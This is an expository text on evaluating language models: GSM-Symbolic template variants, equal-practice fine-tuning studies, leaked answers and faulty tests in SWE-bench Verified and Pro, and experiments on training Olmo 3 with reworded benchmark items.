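Writing a twin by hand takes a lot of work, and it changes everything about a question at once. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) instead turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. In one original question, Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The answer is 62 − 48 = 14 balls. In the template, Sophie's name, the nephew and all the numbers are blanks that a program can fill in. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made 50 versions of each question and gave them to 25 models.

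They also wrote versions with an extra clause that should not change the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
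|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Most models did somewhat worse on questions with new names and numbers, and all did much worse on questions with an irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead copy the steps of solutions in their training data.

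Because the program could change names and numbers separately, the templates also show which changes mattered. Gemma-2-9B-it scored 87 on the original questions, 88.6 when only the names changed, 83.1 when only the numbers changed, and 79.1 when both did. A model that only recited whole remembered questions should also have scored lower when only the names changed.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran a small transfer experiment. They made the questions harder by adding one or two clauses that affected the answer, such as a further discount on a phone call. Then they trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one added clause, built from templates that were not in the test. The model improved slightly on test questions with one added clause but got worse on questions with two, so the gain did not transfer to the next level of difficulty. The experiment covered only one model and one training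 recipe.

### The argument over the drop

The new names and numbers lowered most scores by only a few points, and critics doubted that these drops were real. Each model's original score came from 100 questions. A score of 88 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 80 to 93 percent, so Phi-3.5-mini's fall to 82.1 could be chance. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published on a blog run by the AI conference ICLR, the critics tested each of the 25 models separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new versions. One did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no clear change.

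Two of these four results may come from a copying mistake in the original paper, which lists base and fine-tuned versions of several models. The two versions of Gemma-7B have different scores on the original questions (50 and 33) but identical scores on the new ones, 25.6 with a spread of 3.25. The two versions of Llama-3-8B score 61 and 74 on the original questions, but both score 74.6 on the new ones, with a spread of 2.94. Two such coincidences are very unlikely. If the fine-tuned models' results were entered in both rows, the large loss for base Gemma-7B and the large gain for base Llama-3-8B are not evidence of how those models performed.

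In the published version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues ran their own significance test, comparing the 50 scores on the new versions with the single score on the original questions. They found a significant difference for nearly every model they show, apart from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o. But this test treats the original score as exact, when it is the least certain number in the comparison. By the same test, o1-mini's rise from 93 to 94.5, a difference of one or two questions out of 100, is highly significant.

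The critics' test has the opposite weakness, because it treats the old and new questions as unrelated when each new one is a version of an old one. A model that fails a hard question usually fails its variants too, and a test that takes this into account can detect smaller drops. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) used such a test in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models and let each of the 100 questions have its own difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change, more than the critics had found but far fewer than the original paper implied. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests.

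The other dispute is over arithmetic. The template for Sophie's toys uses at least 100 toys in total and at least 85 bouncy balls, so it cannot produce the original question, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. The ICLR Blogposts critics measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in addition and estimated that it would get all the sums in this template right 82.1 percent of the time, or 86.6 percent with smaller, more realistic numbers. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template.

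Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the numbers grew only slightly and that models can handle them. The two models they checked got at least 98.6 percent of individual calculations right when the answers had up to three digits. Errors add up over several steps, but a model with that accuracy would still get three steps in a row right about 96 percent of the time. The other 4 percent is too little to explain the 8 points that Gemma-2-9B-it lost.

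Each side seems to be right about some of the models. Długosz and colleagues confirm that the numbers in the new versions are larger overall. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also had the models write a short program for each question, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop then disappeared, which suggests that it could work out which calculations to do but often got them wrong. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, however, they found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

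These models all have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and they are now old. The results show how differently two models can fail on the same test, but they provide little evidence about current models.

### Is the irrelevant clause irrelevant?

The ICLR Blogposts critics found the large drops with irrelevant clauses statistically significant for every model, but there is still doubt about what the drops mean. Mentioning in an arithmetic question that five kiwis were small may seem to hint that those five don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

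Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones for the new study. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged only 117 of the added clauses to be truly irrelevant. One rejected clause mentions that bags held 8 kilograms each last season, which a reader could take as the weight to use. On the remaining 117 questions, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

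This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop. But the filter may also have removed fair questions. If one language model wrongly uses a clause in its calculation, others probably do too, so an AI judge could discard the clauses most likely to mislead models along with the ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and often disagreed with GPT-5.5. One judge kept 12 percent and the other 36 percent, although the losses were indistinguishable from zero either way. Human judges who hadn't seen any model's answers would provide a better check.

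### Equal practice before the test

Changing the names and numbers in a test, or even writing new questions, does not remove the advantage a model gets from practice on similar problems. Suppose two models are equally capable, but the developers of one have trained it on half a million school arithmetic problems, none of them from GSM8K. The two models' scores might look like this:

| | Practised model | Unpractised model |
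|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70 | 50 |
| Twin test | 70 | 50 |
| Drop on the twin | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K after both train on the same problems | 71 | 71 |

Neither model's score drops on the twin test, because practice on this kind of question helps exactly as much with the new questions as with the old ones. The first three rows show that the practised model is 20 points better at school arithmetic and did not get its score by memorising the test questions, but they give no reason to expect it to be better at anything else. The difference in practice becomes visible only when both models get the same training, as in the last row.

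In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 base models (models that developers have not yet fine-tuned), ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They suspected that developers had begun in late 2023 to mix exercises resembling the benchmarks into the first stage of training, so they compared models from before and after November 2023.

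Newer models often use more computing power, which would raise their scores anyway. To separate the two effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy and C is the amount of computation in its training. The term r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same amount of computation.

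On GSM8K, that lead was 19 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same set of about 600,000 math problems, with three passes through the set, and tested them again. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the lead fell to about half a point. The same thing happened on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, after fine-tuning on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests.

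| Comparison | Lead before equal practice | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra practice over those without, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Older models with extra practice over those without, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows show a check on the method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only older models and gave some copies extra practice, which created a lead about as large as the real one. This lead also disappeared when they trained every copy on the same material. Practice alone can therefore produce a gap that large.

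### Practice with a question format

The best evidence against memorised answers comes from a different test, MMLU. It normally shows the model four options and asks for a letter. Researchers can instead leave out the options and check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scoring MMLU this way cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than one, so they were mostly better at choosing letters. If they had memorised the answers, they should have kept some advantage, because the questions and answers were the same.

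Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also did the reverse with ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Researchers normally score both tests by the probability a model gives each answer, and the newer models then led by about one point or less on each. When the same questions appeared with lettered options, the lead rose to 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. After the models practiced on lettered questions from other tests, it fell to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

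This is one of the clearest cases of an identical element in AI research. The researchers identified the element, the lettered format, then added and removed it while keeping the questions the same. The lead appeared and disappeared with the format, much as Thorndike's theory would predict. They have no equally direct evidence for GSM8K, where the relevant element could be the answer format, the usual sequence of steps or skill at arithmetic itself.

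### What equal practice can hide

The equal-practice results count against the claim that newer models had become better learners or reasoners for the same amount of computation. They do not show that the newer models' scores were false. Those models were better at school arithmetic, and for someone who wants a model for that purpose, the score matters regardless of how the model achieved it.

That conclusion needs some care, because 600,000 practice problems could hide a real difference in what two models had learned before. A pupil who has understood fractions for years and one who has just had an intensive course may get the same mark on a fractions test, though the first might still be better at using fractions elsewhere. The check with older models shows that equal practice removes an artificial lead, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not create a real difference in ability and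 show that it survives. Their method doesn't erase every difference, since models with more computation still scored higher after the practice. A control benchmark that no model had practised for would help show whether it erased any others.

Testing models after equal practice comes closer to measuring the ability to improve, which Thorndike and Woodworth's tests left out. It shows how much each model can do after the same training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

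### Newly set competition problems

School arithmetic is now too easy to distinguish the best models. GPT-4o scored about 95 percent on GSM8K in 2024, which leaves little room for progress or a visible drop. Researchers who want new questions have mostly turned to mathematics competitions, whose organisers write hard problems every year and keep them secret until the competition.

In 2025, Balunović and colleagues described MathArena, a project that tests models on competition problems as soon as they appear. They found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose problems had been online for some time. But the leading models also did well on harder competitions from 2025. In July of that year, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold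 medal.

Models have since solved problems much harder than those in school competitions. Mathematicians wrote the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark for the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025, and later scores have been far higher.

Even on unpublished competition problems, a model may benefit from practice on decades of earlier competitions, because problem-setters often reuse an idea in a new form. Equal practice could show how much of one model's lead over another comes from such preparation, but it requires training both models further. For the leading models, usually only the companies that own them can do that.

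## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test whose answers had leaked

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix bugs in real software. Unlike new competition problems, its questions and answers were public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection from an older set, and developers soon quoted their scores on it whenever they launched a leading model. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because the answers had leaked into training data.

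### Bug reports as test questions

The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a public report of a bug or request for a feature, that the project has since resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes all the hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while others check that everything else still works.

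In one task, from the web framework Django, the login code queries the database even when nobody has supplied a user name. The official fix adds two lines that stop the process early. Most tasks are about this small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39 percent of the tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52 percent. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

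Developers train coding models on public code, which includes the fixes that projects have adopted. Anyone who downloads Django today also downloads the official answers to many of the Django tasks, with nothing to mark them as answers. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched copies of the projects from just before the training data of Anthropic's Claude 4 models ends, and judged that 326 of the 500 official fixes were still there. Filtering out the benchmark's own files would not remove these fixes. Release notes and online discussions also describe the same changes in different words.

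A model can even find the answer during the test, because a project's stored history includes later changes. Before running a model, Epoch AI deletes all history after the issue and blocks internet access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark explained the slowdown, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of these tasks.

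In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One task is to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue describing the task, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the issue did not describe.

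These percentages apply only to the 138 difficult tasks that OpenAI audited. It found 82 of them faulty, which is about 16 percent of the whole benchmark and already well above the 5 to 10 percent that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent, and a model scoring 80.9 percent would have almost no room to improve.

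The faulty tasks also helped expose leaks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needs a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in "4.1 or 4.2"; it was added in 4.1. A model can't deduce an arbitrary name from a bug report, so passing an unfair test is better evidence of earlier exposure than passing a fair one. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, since programmers often follow naming conventions.

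Hidden tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced stricter tests and found that about one in five fixes that had previously passed were wrong, mostly because of faulty logic or incomplete repairs.

### Reciting the official fixes

To look for leaks in other companies' models too, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to draw out details. Another model judged how much each answer added to what the question had revealed. Where recall seemed strong, a further check looked for questions that had revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks.

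Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of leaked answers than others. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced the substance of the issue and the official fix, down to the line numbers. These details can't be worked out from an ID number, so Gemini must have trained on the task or on a description of it.

GPT-5.2 received part of the description of the Django login task, which made it easy to infer that the function should stop early. Its check for a missing password, which the official fix also includes, is better evidence of memory. OpenAI describes the model's answer as the exact official fix, but the model put the two lines too early in the function, where they would reject users whose name arrives under another label, such as an email address, before the code looks for that name.

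Claude quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the fix deleted these lines. They were in public copies of Astropy before the fix, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the solution.

When a model recites the answer to a task, as Gemini did, it shows that the answer was in the training data, which a score alone can't show. The model might still have been able to write such a short fix without remembering it. A model that can't recite an answer may still have been helped by seeing it in training. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, so its examples can't be used to estimate how many points the leaks added.

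Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave eight models the lines just before each change and asked them to continue. Depending on the model, the continuation exactly matched at least one changed passage in 11.7 to 31.6 percent of tasks. Some matches were probably guesses, because many of the fixes are only a line or two long. The researchers did not run this check on code the models could not have seen.

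Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, had experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece and watch for details the model mentioned before the experts had given them. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65 percent of the tasks, and recall of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18 percent.

### The gap between Verified and Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test from Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Some come from startups' private code. The rest come from public projects whose licences require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms. The researchers expected this requirement to discourage companies from training on the code. GPT-5 solved 23.3 percent of the public tasks, when the best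 models were solving over 70 percent of the tasks in Verified. OpenAI reported scores on both tests for two later models when it launched GPT-5.2.

| Model | Verified | Pro, public tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3 | 50.8 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 55.6 | 24.4 |

Deng and colleagues deliberately made Pro harder than Verified, so GPT-5.2's drop of about 24 points from its 80 on Verified doesn't show how much of its score came from memory. They excluded fixes of ten lines or fewer, and the average solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two lines. An engineer who had never seen either test would also do worse on Pro, and Scale AI itself attributes the lower scores to greater difficulty and realism.

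The gap is the sum of two unknown quantities:

gap = (unpractised score on Verified − unpractised score on Pro) + (points from leaks on Verified − points from leaks on Pro)

An unpractised score here means the score an equally able programmer would get without having seen any of the tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 80 on Verified and 55.6 on Pro, a gap of 24.4 points. If the programmer would score 75 on Verified and 52 on Pro, leaks added 5 points to GPT-5.2's Verified score and 3.6 to its Pro score, and nearly all of the gap exists because Pro is harder. If the programmer would instead score 60 and 55, leaks added 20 points on Verified and almost none on Pro, which explains most of the gap. Both cases fit GPT-5.2's results, and nobody has measured the unpractised scores.

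The gap also shrank too quickly to measure leaks in Verified. It fell from more than 45 points for GPT-5 to about half that for GPT-5.2, although the Verified tasks were just as public. Some of GPT-5's trouble with Pro had little to do with fixing bugs. In 63 percent of its failed attempts, it never submitted a fix, nearly always because of problems with its tools. The software around a model affects Verified scores too. Brand and Denain cite a custom setup that raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3 to 70.2 percent.

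*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, found that Pro also had many faulty tasks. By then, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found that 200 were broken, or 27.4 percent of the public set. Engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

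If nobody could pass a broken task without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 70 percent on Pro and 83.6 percent on Verified, a gap of nearly 14 points even without leaks. The real effect of broken tasks must be smaller, because the best models have scored above 70 percent on Pro. Morph, a software vendor, lists a score of 89.9 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, that model passed at least about two thirds of the broken ones. It could have guessed well, memorized the answers, or produced incomplete fixes that the tests were too weak to catch.

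Pro has also partly leaked. When OpenAI prompted models about it, they reproduced details of some tasks, though never a complete fix. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic has screened both tests for signs of memorised problems and excluded the suspicious ones from its main scores.

A gap between scores on two tests measures lost transfer only if the tests would be equally hard for someone who had practised for neither. GSM1k and the old arithmetic test roughly meet this condition, but SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified do not.

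### Comparisons that control for difficulty

Some of the independent evidence has the same weakness. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) showed two Claude models only the text of an issue and asked which files needed changing. The models named every edited file for 63 to 65 percent of Verified tasks, but for only 8 to 19 percent of tasks in similar collections. The researchers concluded that the models had probably seen the Verified tasks. But the Verified tasks may also have been easier, since naming every file is harder when a fix involves more files, and human reviewers had selected the Verified issues partly for their clear descriptions.

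A more informative result of theirs is how often Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file. The table shows this for Verified and for SWE-rebench, a January 2025 collection.

| Information given | Verified | SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 72.8% | 34.9% |
| Issue and list of files | 83.6% | 87.2% |

Once the model had the file names, its advantage on Verified disappeared. The two sets therefore seem about equally hard on this measure, and the advantage probably came from having learned how the projects name and arrange their files. A model could learn that from Django's code, without training on the benchmark or even the fixes.

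Chen and colleagues removed this kind of familiarity while keeping each task's bug and hidden tests the same. They replaced names consistently throughout each project, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered parts of the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it did.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | −11.2 |
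| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | −14.4 |

The Gemini model was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. For the other three models, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points.

The disguise might have just made the code harder to read. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model, and it solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. But this result is weak evidence because the sample is small. On Verified, the disguise reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. The same drop on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, and chance could have hidden it. The step counts are better evidence. The disguise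 increased the number of steps the model took by 76 percent on Verified but by only 8 percent on the new tasks, so most of the extra work on Verified probably came from losing familiar names.

Knowing Django well helps anyone who works on Django. In Thorndike's terms, this knowledge is an element that the test shares with Django work but not with work on a company's private code, so a Verified score will overstate how useful a model is on private code.

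Wu and colleagues instead removed the tasks whose fixes had probably been in the training data. The best entry in their comparison, from October 2025, solved 394 of the original 500 tasks (78.8 percent) and 130 of the 174 that remained (74.7 percent). But a larger share of the remaining tasks are difficult. Weighting the results to match the original mix of difficulty, based on reviewers' estimates of how long each fix would take, raises the second score to 77.6 percent and reduces the drop from 4.1 points to 1.2. The same correction for an entry that used Claude 4 Sonnet reduces its drop from 8.3 points to 5.3.

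The uncorrected loss was much larger for older models, falling from 42.5 percent of the original score for a 2023 model to 5.2 percent for the best 2025 entry. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better. But their 174 tasks come from the same well-known projects, so the comparison removes the advantage of remembering fixes without removing the advantage of being familiar with the code.

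## Training on reworded test questions: the soft contamination study

Outsiders can't check which SWE-bench answers a leading coding model saw in training, or how often. Spiesberger and colleagues avoided this problem by using Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can download. They searched the data for overlap with benchmarks, then added known amounts of overlap to a model's training and measured how far the gain spread.

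Of the AI studies, the one by Spiesberger and colleagues is probably the closest in design to Thorndike and Woodworth's 1901 experiments. Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise on rectangles, then tested them on rectangles and other shapes. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a different benchmark. They call training on semantic duplicates "soft contamination". If the gain extends to items the model didn't train on in the same benchmark, but not to related benchmarks, they call it "shallow generalization".

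### What counts as a duplicate

MBPP, one of their benchmarks, consists of short Python exercises for beginners. One of them reads "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." Olmo 3's training data includes a function, apparently in the language C, with this single line:

`return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3);`

The official answer uses another language and other names, but the formula is the same. (The training version has a bug. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by 3 gives 1, so the result is a quarter too small.)

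Other pairs are much less alike. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any unbroken stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. The matching training item is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the exercise into the training problem. For example, the string 1001000 becomes −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, and the largest sum of any run is 4.

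Whether this second pair should count as duplicates is debatable. A model that has learned to find the largest sum still has to recognize that the exercise can be converted, and people often miss such connections, as most of Gick and Holyoak's participants did.

A language model sorted 2,350 of the pairs by how the training item differed from the test item. CodeForces is a set of harder problems from programming competitions.

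| Training item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same words | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The opposite problem, with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

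The largest group in both columns contains different problems that need the same algorithm. For CodeForces, the AI judge was told to count a training problem as related if seeing it "could help solve the test problem". This is close to the old circularity, because it defines overlap by the transfer someone expects from it. A second check required the training problem to supply a significant part of the method, which narrows the definition but still depends on a guess about what would help.

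### Searching the training data

The search began with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The standard measure of likeness is the cosine similarity,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of squares of a. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1.

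Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1 percent sample of its far larger earlier-stage data. They compared each test item with about 350 million texts and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether up to 100 of the closest matches were duplicates. Gemini labeled at least one match a duplicate for every MBPP item and about 76 percent of CodeForces items.

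The search probably missed some duplicates, because it covered so little of the early data. The judge also failed to flag about 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which people considered the test problem a special case of the training problem. It rarely flagged pairs that were not duplicates. The figure for MBPP is not surprising, since beginners' exercises cover a small number of standard tasks that programmers have written out many times.

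### Why filters miss them

Most developers filter training data by removing texts that share an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens, with a test item. Most of the published descriptions that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed give an n between 10 and 20. Only one description, for Google's Gemini 2.5, mentions a check on meaning, and it doesn't explain how the check works.

The question about the sphere is ten words long, so it can't contain a run of 13 words unless the filter also covers the code. Matching shorter runs would catch more duplicates but also flag more unrelated text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) gives an example in which two unrelated multiple-choice questions match because their answer options follow the same pattern. The paper also showed early on why rewording matters, reporting that models trained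 on reworded test questions scored as high as GPT-4, then the leading model, on three popular benchmarks.

Spiesberger and colleagues tried standard filters on the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of them. Adjusting a cut-off on embedding similarity doesn't fully solve the problem, because even among the closest matches, with similarities above 0.8, between 15 and 40 percent were not duplicates.

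*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, describes a newer filter that does better by adding a language model as a judge. The filter finds candidates with both n-grams and embeddings, and the judge then examines each one. It removed 20,671 examples from the later training stages, less than 0.1 percent of the data, and these matched 6 percent of the questions in 30 benchmarks. Nvidia tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. It caught 87.5 percent of those from one benchmark and 79.1 percent from the other, with a single false alarm. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 6.5 percent, because Nvidia altered known questions, while many of Olmo 3's duplicates are separate problems that need the same algorithm.

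*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. As a language model processes a question, it computes intermediate numbers for each token. It can write an answer from these numbers alone, but training requires the tokens themselves. Benchmark makers could therefore publish the numbers and keep the text private. The numbers work only with the model that produced them, so they would have to be translated for other models. Even if this method succeeds, it can't prevent duplicates that nobody copied, because programmers will keep writing functions for the volume of a sphere independently of any benchmark.

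### Murder mysteries

For the main experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers questions. They took half of a benchmark and had a stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.5, write out the reasoning for each item. They then trained separate copies of Olmo 3 on the exact items, on semantic duplicates, or on the texts from Olmo 3's own training data with the highest embedding similarity to the benchmark. They used the last set to test whether practice on the same topic is enough to raise scores.

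The clearest results came from MuSR, a set of 250 long murder mysteries with two suspects each. A program builds each mystery from a logical tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity, so the researchers could tell a new story from the same tree or change facts that don't affect the answer. True Detective, the control benchmark, is another set of detective puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

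| Training material | Practised half | Unpractised half | True Detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New story, one fact changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| New story, all facts about the innocent suspect changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar text, fine-tuning data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| Similar text, reinforcement learning data | – | 65.3 | 26.7 |

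Training on either exact copies or rewordings of the test questions raised scores by about 20 points or more on both halves of the test. Training on similar text made almost no difference, and the control's scores stayed flat.

The model gained equally on the two halves, so having seen a particular mystery gave it no measurable benefit. It had learned something that worked on all of them, such as a routine for comparing two suspects. The teacher's reasoning may have been important to this. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 91.6 percent on MuSR and GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.0. In shorter runs, Olmo 3 reached about 86 to 87 percent after training on Claude's reasoning and 81 to 83 percent after training on GPT-4.1 mini's.

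The experiment needed one more group, trained on new mysteries that don't correspond to any test item, and the researchers had the program to generate them. If new mysteries raised scores as much as reworded test items did, removing duplicates from the training data would not remove the advantage. The better remedy would be to give every model equal practice before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

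The similar texts can't take the place of this group. *Soft contamination*, an earlier version of the study posted on a co-author's website, reports that even the closest matches for MuSR had a similarity of only about 0.4 and that none resembled its mysteries. Training on them shows that loosely related text doesn't help, but it doesn't show how much a different kind of murder mystery would help.

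The flat control is also weak evidence. Olmo 3 scored near chance on True Detective before any training, so the puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show. Each score also has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a real gain of nine or ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Six other tests, including science questions and common sense, provide better evidence against a broad gain. Olmo 3 started well above chance on them, and none of its scores moved by more than 1.4 points after the MuSR training. This counts against anything like formal discipline. It is weaker evidence about whether the model improved on other detective stories, where a follower of Thorndike would expect transfer.

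### Python exercises and logic puzzles

The other two benchmarks gave different results. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote alternative solutions to each exercise, with a comment above every line of code. The control was HumanEval, another set of short Python problems. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles whose clues determine, for instance, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Its control was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

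| Training material | Practised half | Unpractised half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MBPP** | | | |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar text | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Clues shuffled, categories replaced | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
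| Clues shuffled, reworded | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| All three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
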